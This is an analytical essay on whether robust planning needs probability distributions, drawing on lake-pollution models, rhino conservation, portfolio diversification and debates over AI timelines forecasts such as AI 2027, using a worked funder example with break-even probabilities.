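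A plan consists of a starting level of pollution, a maximum yearly increase and a safety margin. The town's scientists think the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.9, with a best guess of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.138. If the town fully trusts that distribution, the plan with the highest expected utility is Strategy A, which starts with pollution of 0.31. Strategy G is far more cautious and starts with pollution near zero.

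*Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for the university course ENGS 199.20, partly reproduces the model. The lecturer had to guess some details, including Strategy G's settings, so the totals below are only a rough guide to the original results. Each total covers a century, discounted at 3% a year.

| True threshold | Strategy A | Strategy G | Regret of the worse plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
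| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293.4 |

Caution lowers the town's score by about 8 points if the scientists are roughly right. If they are badly wrong, Strategy A lowers it by nearly 300, because it pushes the lake over the threshold before the town has learned enough to stop.

Lempert and Collins tested three ideas of robustness: trading some performance under the best guess for less dependence on it, keeping regret low across a wide range of thresholds, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust plans may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough plans to choose from. The number of plans matters because a town with only plans A and G must choose between two extremes, while a longer list may include a plan that gives up little in either case.

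The first of these ideas uses a probability openly. It scores each plan as

z × (expected regret under the best guess) + (1 − z) × (expected regret under the worst distribution)

where z is the town's confidence in the best guess. With the lecturer's figures, and taking the two thresholds in the table as the two cases, Strategy A wins only if z is above 97.4%, or odds of about 37 to 1.

But a town that maximised expected utility would also choose G over A if it gave the low threshold even a 3% chance. Strategy A looks good only under a distribution that puts the chance of a threshold below 0.4 at roughly one in 500, which is remarkably confident for people judging from other lakes nearby. So the comparison shows how much harm a narrow prior can do when one mistake is far worse than the other, but not that the town would do better with no prior than with a suitably wide one.

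Later work on the same kind of lake reached similar conclusions. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) found in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* that the expected-utility plan deteriorates severely when the assumed probabilities are wrong. According to *The Lake Problem*, an online guide, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock found in 2003 that people who maximise expected utility while unsure of the threshold can make the lake collapse repeatedly.

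Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three ways of searching for plans for the lake. The first optimised for a single reference future, the second for several chosen futures, and the third for robustness across a whole set of futures. Here too, the searches that took more account of robustness produced plans that held up better when tested on new futures but did worse in each reference future. The researchers considered the second method a practical compromise.

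McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, compared expected utility with two criteria that give more weight to the worst cases. They used a model of the world economy in which the climate can cross a threshold. The two cautious criteria favoured spending more on cutting emissions in the near term. Both still used probabilities, so a planner can be cautious without giving them up.

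### Captive breeding for the Sumatran rhino

Researchers have very rarely used a robust method to reanalyse a decision that was based on explicit probabilities and failed in practice. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, describes one such case. In 1987 conservation biologists asked experts how likely various threats to the Sumatran rhino were, and compared three options by expected utility: moving the animals, creating a new reserve, and breeding them in captivity. They recommended captive breeding. Policymakers adopted it, and Sprenger calls the consequences disastrous.

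In 2005 Helen Regan and colleagues reanalysed the decision with info-gap theory, which is used to measure how wrong the estimates can be before a plan no longer meets its goal. Captive breeding ranked first only if the estimates were nearly right, and a new reserve did better when the errors were larger. Sprenger blames the failure on accidents in the small captive population, and suggests that experts may have underestimated how likely these were.

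Regan and colleagues' simplified table, which Sprenger reprints, makes that explanation less convincing.

| | Poaching | Loss of habitat | Accidents in a small population | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Payoff of a new reserve | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Payoff of captive breeding | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

The table lists accidents as the most likely threat and rates captive breeding as almost worthless if they happen. If the other threats keep their relative odds, accidents would need a probability of about 85% for a new reserve to come out ahead. So either the experts were wrong about more than that probability, perhaps about how well the animals would breed, or the rhinos were unlucky. Nobody knows how a new reserve would have fared against poachers, so this single case is an incomplete test of the two methods.

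### What people choose when they see scenarios or forecasts

*Testing the scenario hypothesis* (Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues, 2017) also compared the methods, by asking participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a good deal of uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool to explore many strategies. The tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios to one group and as a forecast to the other.

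The two groups explored the options in much the same way, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose plans that did well across the whole range of uncertainty. The researchers attribute this mostly to the extra attention that group paid to the worst futures.

This experiment confirms that the format changes what people choose, but not that they choose better. Someone who concentrates on the worst case will choose well if that case is a serious possibility and waste money if it isn't, but a robust plan counts as a success in the experiment either way.

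In Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc's *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions* (2012), participants decided each night whether to pay to treat roads against ice. Leaving the roads untreated cost them more than treatment if the temperature fell below freezing. Participants who received the probability of freezing along with the predicted temperature made better decisions than those who received only the temperature. They also lost less trust in the forecasts when these turned out to be wrong.

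Weather forecasters can check each day's predictions the next day, so their probabilities deserve trust. That experiment also compared probabilities with a single best guess, which defenders of scenarios also dislike. The missing experiment would give one group scenarios and the other a distribution, make the distribution unreliable in some rounds, and score both groups on results. The group with the distribution would probably do better when it was reliable, and it would be useful to know how unreliable it must be before the scenario group does better.

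### Dividing money equally

Finance allows the closest thing to a fair comparison, because researchers can apply a rule to past data and check it against what happened next. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) used seven sets of returns to compare 14 models for dividing money among assets with a rule that ignores the data and puts an equal share into each asset. Some of the models were designed to reduce errors in the estimates.

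None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on the three measures used: return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would value as much as the portfolio's uncertain return, and the amount of trading required.

Equal division can outperform optimising models because the models need so many estimates. To divide money optimally among 25 assets, an investor needs 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. Average returns are especially hard to estimate. If an asset's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, ten years of data give its average with a standard error of about 6 points, which is more than the true difference between many pairs of assets. An optimiser puts the most money into the asset with the highest estimated return, which is often one whose past returns were merely lucky. For returns like those of American shares,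 DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

In their 2010 paper *In Defense of Optimization*, Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington disputed the lesson. They blamed the models' poor results on the short recent samples used to estimate returns. With longer samples, or even with simple, plausible assumptions, their optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones.

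The two findings fit together fairly well, since both imply that decent estimates help and bad ones are worse than none. Dividing money equally also amounts to acting as if one had a prior, because an investor who thought that all the assets had the same prospects and moved together to the same degree would do the same. DeMiguel and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against estimating a distribution from a short record, but weaker evidence against starting with a prior that treats the assets alike and changing it only on strong evidence.

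Equal division should do badly when the chooser can already see how the options differ. It differs from Laplace's rule in that it spreads money equally over plans instead of weight over futures. If the funder puts a third of her budget into each of Sprint, Hedge and Build, she gets about 6.7 if AI comes Early and 6.3 if it comes Late. The maximin split, with four fifths in Hedge and one fifth in Build, gives 6.8 in both cases, so equal division is worse whichever happens. The result of equal division also depends on which plans are listed. If someone adds Crash and each plan gets a quarter of the money, she gets 8 in Early and about 4.3 in Late. Her budget now favours an early arrival, although she has learned nothing about when AI will come. Equal division is less of a problem for investors, because the price of an asset with obviously better prospects soon rises.

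### Why there is so little evidence

Most of the evidence for robust planning comes from simulations. In a typical example, summarised by PIK, the Potsdam institute for climate research, Lempert and Groves tested a southern California water agency's plan in 2010 and found that letting the plan adapt removed 72% of its high-cost outcomes. Adding faster work on groundwater storage and recycling removed more than 80%. These are shares of simulated futures, so they depend on which futures the analysts sampled, and most of the decades in question are still to come.

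Few long-range plans, whether made with or without probabilities, are old enough to evaluate. For those that are, planners can observe only how the plan they followed performed in the future that happened. They need a model to calculate how another plan would have done, and the model is often what people disagreed about when planning.

A short record is also biased against robust plans, which, like insurance, help most in rare cases. Suppose one lake in 20 had a threshold of 0.3, the rest had a threshold of 0.9, and the lecturer's figures were right. Strategy G would then beat Strategy A by about 7 points per lake on average but do worse at 19 lakes out of 20. Someone who reviewed ten such lakes would have about a 60% chance of seeing Strategy G do worse at all ten.

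## Does robust planning for AI need a distribution over timelines?

People planning for AI need some judgement about timelines before they can follow robust advice, but that judgement can be much vaguer than a distribution. The argument over this took its current form in June 2025, when titotal criticised the timelines model behind AI 2027 and recommended robust plans instead. Most of the disputed dates are still in the future, so neither side can yet cite results.

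### titotal's advice and Lifland's reply

The model estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. It relies heavily on METR's measurements of time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes with a given reliability, in this case 80%.

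titotal thought the model had little support in either data or theory. The forecasters gave about 40% of their weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, and even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whether AI starts at 15 minutes or at 15 nanoseconds. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted a different curve to them just as well, which put the time horizon in 2030 at a few months. The team had also publicised a graph that didn't come from the model. titotal concluded that plans resting on forecasts of this standard were doomed. People should look for plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" and avoid actions that could blow up in their faces if they turned out to be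 badly wrong.

Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, mostly accepted this advice. He agreed that, with some exceptions, people shouldn't do things that would go badly wrong if AI came late. But he wanted to know how much probability titotal put on early timelines, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. He found it hard to see how to carry out robust plans without "at least a vague idea of the distribution of likelihood of various possibilities".

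This is a modest version of the practical claim. Lifland didn't say that people must calculate from a prior, or that every sensible choice reveals one.

One of titotal's defenders answered a similar challenge by saying that sceptics like titotal deliberately have no number, because they have looked at the arguments for rapid, transformative progress and found them too weak to be worth weighing. Ignoring that possibility saves effort, but for planning it has the same effect as giving early arrival a probability of zero, which is a strong opinion rather than extreme uncertainty. titotal also expressed confidence that AI could not reach superintelligence quickly through better software alone. So titotal seems to have a view about which futures are likely, though not one detailed enough to be a distribution.

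### Which model should people use instead?

Another commenter asked which less shoddy model people should base their life decisions on. titotal had declined to offer an alternative, saying it would probably be shaky too.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made a similar point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He accepted a good part of the technical critique, but insisted that nobody can put off decisions until the models improve and that "you have to have a probability distribution". He appealed to Bayes' rule, which is a method for revising a probability given new evidence. This is a poor argument for the procedural claim, because the rule doesn't supply the starting probability it needs, and someone with a set of priors can apply it to each of them in turn.

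Mowshowitz is more persuasive when he compares using a flawed forecast with the alternative. Someone who refuses to use one will usually act on a hunch instead, and nobody can check a hunch the way titotal checked the model's code.

A third commenter replied that a bad model can be worse than none. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted that Soviet output would overtake American output. Governments justified austerity with research on public debt in which a spreadsheet average mistakenly omitted several countries. These cases are good reasons not to trust models too much, but they don't show that people can decide without any view of the odds, and the commenter didn't claim that. He thought people could rely on reasons and arguments that nobody has turned into numbers, which is enough to reject the procedural claim but not Lifland's.

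Gregory Lewis, another participant, defended titotal differently. He thought it was an open question how people should decide under severe uncertainty. But he read titotal as urging people who want to use models to consider a wide range of them, including some in which progress slows or stops, and to give very little weight to the one behind AI 2027.

titotal had drawn six curves that could each claim to fit METR's data, without endorsing any of them. They give very different dates for a superhuman coder, depending also on how long a time horizon such a coder would need. Lifland had put the requirement at 10 years, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic at six weeks.

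| Curve | Six-week tasks | Ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% quicker than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the pace of 2024–25 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that soon levels off | never | never |

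Lewis's suggestion leads back to a distribution. To combine the curves, the funder has to weight them, and those weights imply probabilities for different dates. With equal weights, the chance of six-week tasks before 2030 would be four in six, or 67%. If she followed Lewis's advice to its limit and dropped AI 2027's curve, the chance would fall only to three in five, or 60%. So she could accept titotal's whole case against the model and still take an early date seriously. But these percentages depend on which curves titotal chose to draw, just as a robustness score depends on which futures an analyst samples, and titotal said the six were not equally likely.

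### Ruling out actions that could blow up

titotal's second piece of advice, to avoid actions that could blow up, looks like something people can follow without any odds. The funder can try it on her table. She has Sprint (10 if AI comes Early, 0 if Late), Hedge (8 and 5) and Build (2 and 14), and she can also leave the money in the bank, which we can suppose pays 0 in Early and 4 in Late.

If a plan counts as failing when it yields less than 3 in any future, only Hedge passes, and she can choose it without asking how likely Early is. If she sets the threshold at 1 instead, Sprint and the bank fail, but Hedge and Build both pass. Under expected utility, the choice between them depends on whether the probability of Early is above 0.6. Lifland's complaint applies only to the second case. A planner needs no probabilities when the filter leaves one plan, but it will often leave several.

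The advice may also leave no plans. Suppose the funder adds a future in which AI arrives before she can spend any of the money. Every plan has a payoff of 0 there, so every plan blows up. She can deal with this case fairly easily, because people usually say an action blew up when another would have done better, and here none would have. A story in which one particular plan backfires is harder to deal with. For example, a hostile government might take over Hedge's half-built institutions and do great harm with them. A determined critic could tell a story like this about any plan, including the bank, so the advice forbids every plan unless the funder dismisses some of these stories as too far-fetched.

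So she has to judge which futures are plausible, but this doesn't amount to a distribution. To dismiss a future, she only has to believe that its probability is below some level, and countless distributions are consistent with that belief. She can still be deeply uncertain in the strict sense, which means she can list the plausible futures but not rank them.

The probability below which a funder can ignore a future depends on how bad that future is. If she is willing to lose one point on average by ignoring it, she can ignore a loss of 10 points when its probability is below 10%, but a loss of 1,000 points only when its probability is below 0.1%. She therefore can't use one list of plausible futures for every purpose. A future in which AI kills everyone needs a much stronger case for dismissal than one in which a research grant goes to waste. titotal's confidence about software matters most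 here, because it removes some of the early, disastrous futures from the list. Someone without that confidence would have to keep them, and would find that different actions fail badly.

### Inaction is also a bet

titotal warned against actions that could blow up. A reply on LessWrong, by someone who works on AI governance, pointed out that staying put can blow up too. A person who keeps an ordinary job and makes no preparations has bet on a late arrival, whether or not they have a model of it. In the funder's case, the bank fails the same test as Sprint.

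The reply listed decisions that people said they had based on short timelines. Some had moved into AI safety work, and some had put off having children, starting a PhD or buying a house. Some were saving more, while others were putting off saving and giving to alignment research instead. The reply called all of these reasonable hedges, since none would do irreversible damage if AI came late. That seems too generous about delaying children, because some people who wait will no longer be able to have them. The filter is also limited because it may pass both saving more and saving less. These are opposite responses to the same worry, and someone choosing between them needs to know more than that neither is ruinous.

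The reply went further on AI governance, claiming that there may be no plan that is robust to extreme uncertainty, or no good one. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might immediately go into state-level policy or ally with the current US administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade becoming an expert in industry or at a federal institution. A compromise could turn out badly on either timeline. The reply described this as close to a "corner solution", an economist's term for a case where the best choice lies at one extreme.

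Whether this is right depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a group of funders puts a share s of its effort into work for an early arrival and the rest into work for a late one. If each unit of effort is worth the same as the last, the group gets 10s if AI comes Early and 10(1 − s) if it comes Late. With a probability p of Early, its expected payoff is

10 × [ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

which is highest at s = 1 if p is above one half and at s = 0 if p is below it. At 49% the group should put everything into late-arrival work, and at 51% everything into early-arrival work. An even split guarantees 5 whatever happens, only half of what the right extreme would pay.

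Now suppose returns diminish, so that the payoffs are 10√s and 10√(1 − s). The best split becomes

s / (1 − s) = (p / (1 − p))<sup>2</sup>

If the probability of early arrival is 49%, the group should put 48% of its effort into early-arrival work. At 51% it should put in 52%, and at 40% it should still put in 31%. Small mistakes about the odds now lead to only small mistakes in the split. An even split guarantees a payoff of about 7.1 in either future.

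The reply noted that governance work of both kinds is neglected and nowhere near saturation. This suggests that returns are not yet falling much, which favours putting all effort into one kind. But a field has options that one person lacks. Someone may have to choose between being a lobbyist this year and a professor in ten years' time, while a field can have some people doing each. Those specialists will often do better than people who all compromise, much as a mix of Sprint and Build could beat a poor middle option in an earlier section.

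If the best plan really is a corner solution, knowing the odds is very valuable, because a group that misjudges which side of one half they fall on wastes all its effort. The group could still act without the odds by splitting its effort evenly and accepting a lower guaranteed payoff. So the argument suggests that robust plans sacrifice a lot of payoff, but not that they are impossible to follow. Applying it also takes little information, since the group only has to judge which kind of work has the higher expected payoff. The reply said that rough evidence might be enough, and conceded that in governance overreacting to short timelines might do more harm than underreacting.

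### Ranges instead of medians

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written at length in defence of imprecise probabilities, thinks many of the faults titotal found result from forcing exact numbers onto vague beliefs. He doesn't claim that titotal would agree.

He argues that forecasters deserve trust to the extent that something has trained their intuitions to be accurate. People who forecast elections or wars find out fairly soon whether they were right, but nobody gets that feedback about the arrival of AGI. The subject is also unusually complicated, and well-informed people continue to disagree about it. Success at other kinds of forecasting therefore doesn't show that anyone can place the median date to within a few years. Even a forecaster who gives a very wide spread of dates can be too precise about the median.

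DiGiovanni suggests that someone who wavers between estimates of 40 and 50, with no good reason to prefer either, should keep both numbers and everything between them. He still rules out some numbers. For example, he trusts his sense that AI is progressing too fast for 2060 to be a reasonable median.

For the funder, a range of medians can be enough to choose a plan. If the chance of arrival is the same every year and the median is m years away, the probability of arrival within five years is 1 − 2<sup>−5/m</sup>. Medians from 8 to 20 years give her a probability of Early between 16% and 35%, and Build is best throughout that range. If she also can't rule out a median of 3 years, the range extends to 69%. The maximality rule, which DiGiovanni follows, then permits Build and Hedge but excludes Sprint.

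Another commenter objected that for most questions about the long-run effects of an action, an honest range of probabilities would run almost from 0 to 1 and leave people unable to decide. He thought that people would do better in practice by acting on their best estimates, with allowances for faulty models and for actions that could do great harm. DiGiovanni answered that his view gives no special status to doing nothing. When several options are permissible, people still have to pick one and can do so on other grounds, such as their concern for people close to them. He added that everyday beliefs are only slightly imprecise, so people can still make ordinary decisions such as whether to eat.

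This answer works for everyday decisions. It helps much less with the decisions in dispute, where someone wants to do good for the world at large and the long run matters a great deal. In those cases, DiGiovanni's ranges may well be so wide that nearly any plan would be permissible, and he accepts that impartial concern for the consequences would then give the funder no reason to choose one plan over another.

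He rejects the procedural claim if it means that people need a single prior, but he still thinks beliefs about AI should be probabilistic. A set of priors is one way to have the "vague idea" that Lifland asked for. Lifland told him he totally agreed that nobody could pin the numbers down to high precision, and that he valued the models mainly for offering new frameworks for thinking about timelines. They still disagree about whether a forecaster who accepts this limit on precision should publish a median or a range.

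### Actions that suit any timeline

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2025 that people should talk much less about timelines and find something to do that works on any timeline. She wrote that people whose plans change with every small change in the forecasts have probably chosen too fragile a plan. Her own plan is to campaign for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, which makes sense whether progress is fast or slow because it doesn't depend on exactly how capable the systems have become.

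She also described a mistake people make with medians. They abandon a project that would peak in 2029 and spend months searching for a quicker one, as though work counted only if they finished it before the median date. But a project can do some good every year before it peaks, and by definition there is an even chance that AI arrives after the median. This is good advice, and part of it is to think about the whole distribution.

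The most substantial reply made that point directly. It agreed that people plan too much around a median year, and said that planning around a distribution leads to more robust choices. It then listed decisions that do depend on dates:

- which politicians to approach, since the current US administration may or may not make the most important decisions
- whether to spend effort on public communication now, if the people who later decide won't remember it
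- whether to spend years on graduate school or technical training
- when philanthropists should spend their money
- how much to invest in technical safety research on today's kind of model, which future systems may not resemble

Another commenter gave a sharper example of the first. Someone who wants to influence party politics should specialise much more in Republicans if transformative AI is likely before January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. If it is likely to come later, the next president could as easily be a Democrat. Mowshowitz likewise thinks 2028 is very different from 2029. Others found most of this detail useless. One thought it mattered whether AI was 2, 5, 20 or many more years away, but that finer distinctions often didn't. These views are compatible, because a year's difference matters only to plans with a deadline between the two dates.

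A pause may not suit every timeline either. A commenter raised Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one during very rapid progress, when it would matter most. Elmore replied that trying to time it was too clever, and that campaigning now builds support instead of using it up. Another commenter backed her with research finding that US presidents tend to gain influence when they get laws passed. But an early campaign that fails may not benefit in the same way, and a third commenter thought a pause was very unlikely soon without a rise in public concern. Elmore could still be right that people will be readier to accept a pause after a frightening incident if they have already heard of the idea. But if Shulman is right, the best time to campaign depends on when AI will arrive, and the case that the plan suits any timeline is much weaker.

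Elmore's case also relies on a judgement of likelihood, since she begins by saying that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close. One comment in the same discussion suggested that the exact risk hardly matters once it is above about 5%. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million, or a century away, would have much less reason to want a pause now. Elmore doesn't need to forecast dates because she is confident that the danger is already great enough to justify a pause.

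### How the AI 2027 team has restated its view

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, answered titotal within days. They promised to correct several mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for finding them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that the critique wouldn't move their median by much, though Lifland later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

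He has since restated his view in an interview with Filan (2026) for *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. He said that titotal had made some good points and that the team had changed the model in response. But he disagreed with basically all of titotal's arguments about whether such forecasts are worth making. By then Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to about 2030, and he still put about 20% on AGI by the end of 2027. Lifland suspected that recent progress would make both men's dates earlier again.

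Lifland also told Filan that the name AI 2027 had led people to focus on 2027 more than the team expected. A footnote on the scenario's front page, quoted in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, described the story as roughly the team's mode, or most likely course of events, with a somewhat later median. Someone who quit a PhD because of the title was therefore using only part of the forecast. When a forecast is spread over many years, even the most likely year may have only a small share of the probability, so a plan that works only in that year will usually fail.

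In the model that replaced AI 2027's, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for superintelligence each span more than 100 years from the 10th to the 90th percentile, according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. A planner who adopted either forecast would have probabilities to work with, but would still need a plan for a range of dates about as wide as the extreme uncertainty titotal had in mind.

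## How rough can the prior be and still settle the choice?

A very rough prior can settle a choice between two plans if it falls clearly on one side of the break-even probability, the probability at which the plans have equal expected utility. Two break-even probabilities matter for the funder, and she can calculate both before she has any opinion about AI.

### The funder's two boundaries

If p is the probability of Early, the expected payoffs are:

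- Sprint: 10p
- Hedge: 8p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 3p
- Build: 2p + 14(1 − p) = 14 − 12p

Build and Hedge are equally good at p = 0.6, and Hedge and Sprint at p = 5/7 (about 0.714). As before, Build is best below the first boundary, Hedge between the two, and Sprint above the second. A funder who can't decide whether p is 10% or 50% can choose Build without settling the question, since both values are below 0.6.

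When the Early payoffs triple, as in an earlier section, the boundaries fall to 0.33 and 0.45. Doubling the Early payoffs has the same effect on the choice as doubling the odds of Early.

In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord puts about one chance in five on transformative AI within five years. He also reports Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, so he gave slightly more than an even chance of reaching that milestone within five years. The two milestones differ, but if we treat them as the same, both men would choose Build with the original payoffs. With the tripled payoffs, Ord would still choose Build, but Kokotajlo would choose Sprint. A disagreement about timelines affects the decision only when the probability at which the best choice changes lies between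 the two estimates.

### Where the forecasts stand

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who publish their forecasts through the AI Futures Project, have both shifted them by decades. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, and then to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and later to January 2035.

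Since then both have moved their forecasts earlier again. They also forecast when there will be an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines. In a comment to AI Futures Project, a reader who checked the charts put Kokotajlo's new median for AI that matches top experts at November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. In a July interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said his median for full automation of AI research and development was the end of 2028.

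The August update includes a forecasting method simple enough to check by hand. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady pace:

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub> [(speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 now, a speed-up of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. That is 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the speed-up is only 1.2 now, the top of the range METR found in a study of programmers, the date moves to spring 2029. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

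Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have instead moved their estimates later since early 2025. The median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 by October 2025. In September 2026, a reader of the August update reported it as February 2033. The system has to meet several criteria, and according to Manifold's question of the same name, one is reliably passing a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it.

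The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect a much longer wait, though for a demanding version of AGI, one that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports the institute's survey from April and May, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050. Since the previous summer, the panel had raised its expectations of how much impact AI will have by 2040.

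The funder can turn each forecast into a rough chance of arrival within five years. The conversions below assume a steady yearly chance for Metaculus and the expert panel. For Kokotajlo's August forecast, they use the shape of the distribution Ord reported, compressed to fit the new median.

| Forecast | Median | Chance within five years | Best plan | Best plan if Early payoffs triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
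| Expert panel | 2050, if before 2100 | about 10% | Build | Build |
| Ord | 2038 | about 20% | Build | Build |
| Metaculus | February 2033 | about 42% | Build | Hedge |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reported him | 2030 | just over 50% | Build | Sprint |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | November 2028 | about 70% | Hedge | Sprint |

With the original payoffs, four of the five forecasts lead to Build, although their medians span 20 years. Only Kokotajlo's August forecast is past the first boundary, and it is just short of the second.

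Even that crossing is doubtful, because AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts on the condition that progress is as fast as technically feasible. The funder has to allow for governments and companies slowing progress, as OpenAI did several times this summer. If she accepts the 70% but sees a 20% chance that a slowdown will push arrival past five years, her probability is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and she returns to Build. That condition matters more for her decision than the 17-year gap between the Metaculus and expert-panel medians, since both forecasts lead to Build.

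### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree so much that someone with a narrow range of dates has to believe that hardly any of her peers know better than she does. Many of those peers have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo's 80% interval, for example, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave 28% to the current presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to everything later. A planner who treated the next term as certain because it is the most likely would be ignoring almost two thirds of the distribution.

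He concludes that a minister may not simply pick whichever credible date suits her, any more than a mayor may ignore a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. He thinks people should hedge against early arrival, when the world is least prepared, by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. They should also take late arrival seriously, because by 2035 there may be different leading companies, different AI techniques and a much stronger Chinese chip industry, and plans that depend on today's politics may be useless.

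If transformative AI arrives late, slow projects also have time to have an effect. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years from planning to having a real effect. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

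This calculation uses a single number from his distribution, the chance of arrival before the book takes effect. It also gives a break-even probability. If a slow project would do m times as much good as a quick one, but nothing if AI comes first, it is the better choice as long as the chance of AI coming first is below

1 − 1/m

A book worth 1.25 times the quick alternative breaks even at Ord's 20%. A book worth three times the alternative breaks even at 67%, so even someone who shared Kokotajlo's view from early 2026 should write it. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

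The 80% is probably a little high, because a book published a few months before transformative AI has hardly any time to influence anyone. On the other side, Ord recognises that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and for some direct work this can matter more than the risk of being late.

### Does effort count for more if AI comes soon?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but thought that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also argued that the same work does more good if AI comes soon, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. He thought that early arrival was riskier, and that most work does more good where the risk is higher. People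 may also think more clearly about events that feel close.

Leverage shifts the boundaries in the same way as the tripled payoffs. If each unit of effort does k times as much good in Early as the original table assumes, the boundary between Build and Hedge is at 9 / (9 + 6k). Someone who gives Early a 50% chance should switch from Build to Hedge once k is above 1.5, and to Sprint once it is above 2.5. Someone at Ord's 20% should stay with Build until k reaches 6. The choice of plan depends only on the odds of Early multiplied by k, so Ord and Greenblatt could choose the same plan while disagreeing about dates, if the one who thinks Early is less likely also thinks leverage is higher by the right amount.

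Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates these two factors and questions the second. It treats neglect and the higher risk of an AI takeover as important but not decisive. Greenblatt himself sees some force in the counterargument that work on making a good future better, as opposed to preventing a catastrophe, may have more leverage if AI comes late. He doubts this, and doubts that such work should be a large share of the total, but says he is very uncertain.

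He also claims that work aimed at short timelines remains fairly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. This claim could matter more than leverage. In the funder's table, Sprint is worth nothing in Late. If it were worth 6 there, Sprint would match Build when the probability of Early is 50%. For someone who puts that probability at 20%, it would have to be worth 12, almost as much as Build's 14. Another commenter doubted that short-timeline work is even harmless, since companies such as Anthropic have used the prospect of early arrival to justify building more advanced AI. A third didn't think Greenblatt's advice was addressed to employees of such companies. The funder can investigate how well short-timeline work transfers to longer timelines by looking at what past projects achieved, which is easier than working out when AI will arrive.

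### Portfolios across many people

Much of Ord's advice is for communities and funders, who choose a whole portfolio of work. He suspects that people already working on AI risk may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it, but admits that it is hard to know what everyone is doing. One reader disagreed and thought that too few people were trying to delay transformative AI, which would help most if it is close.

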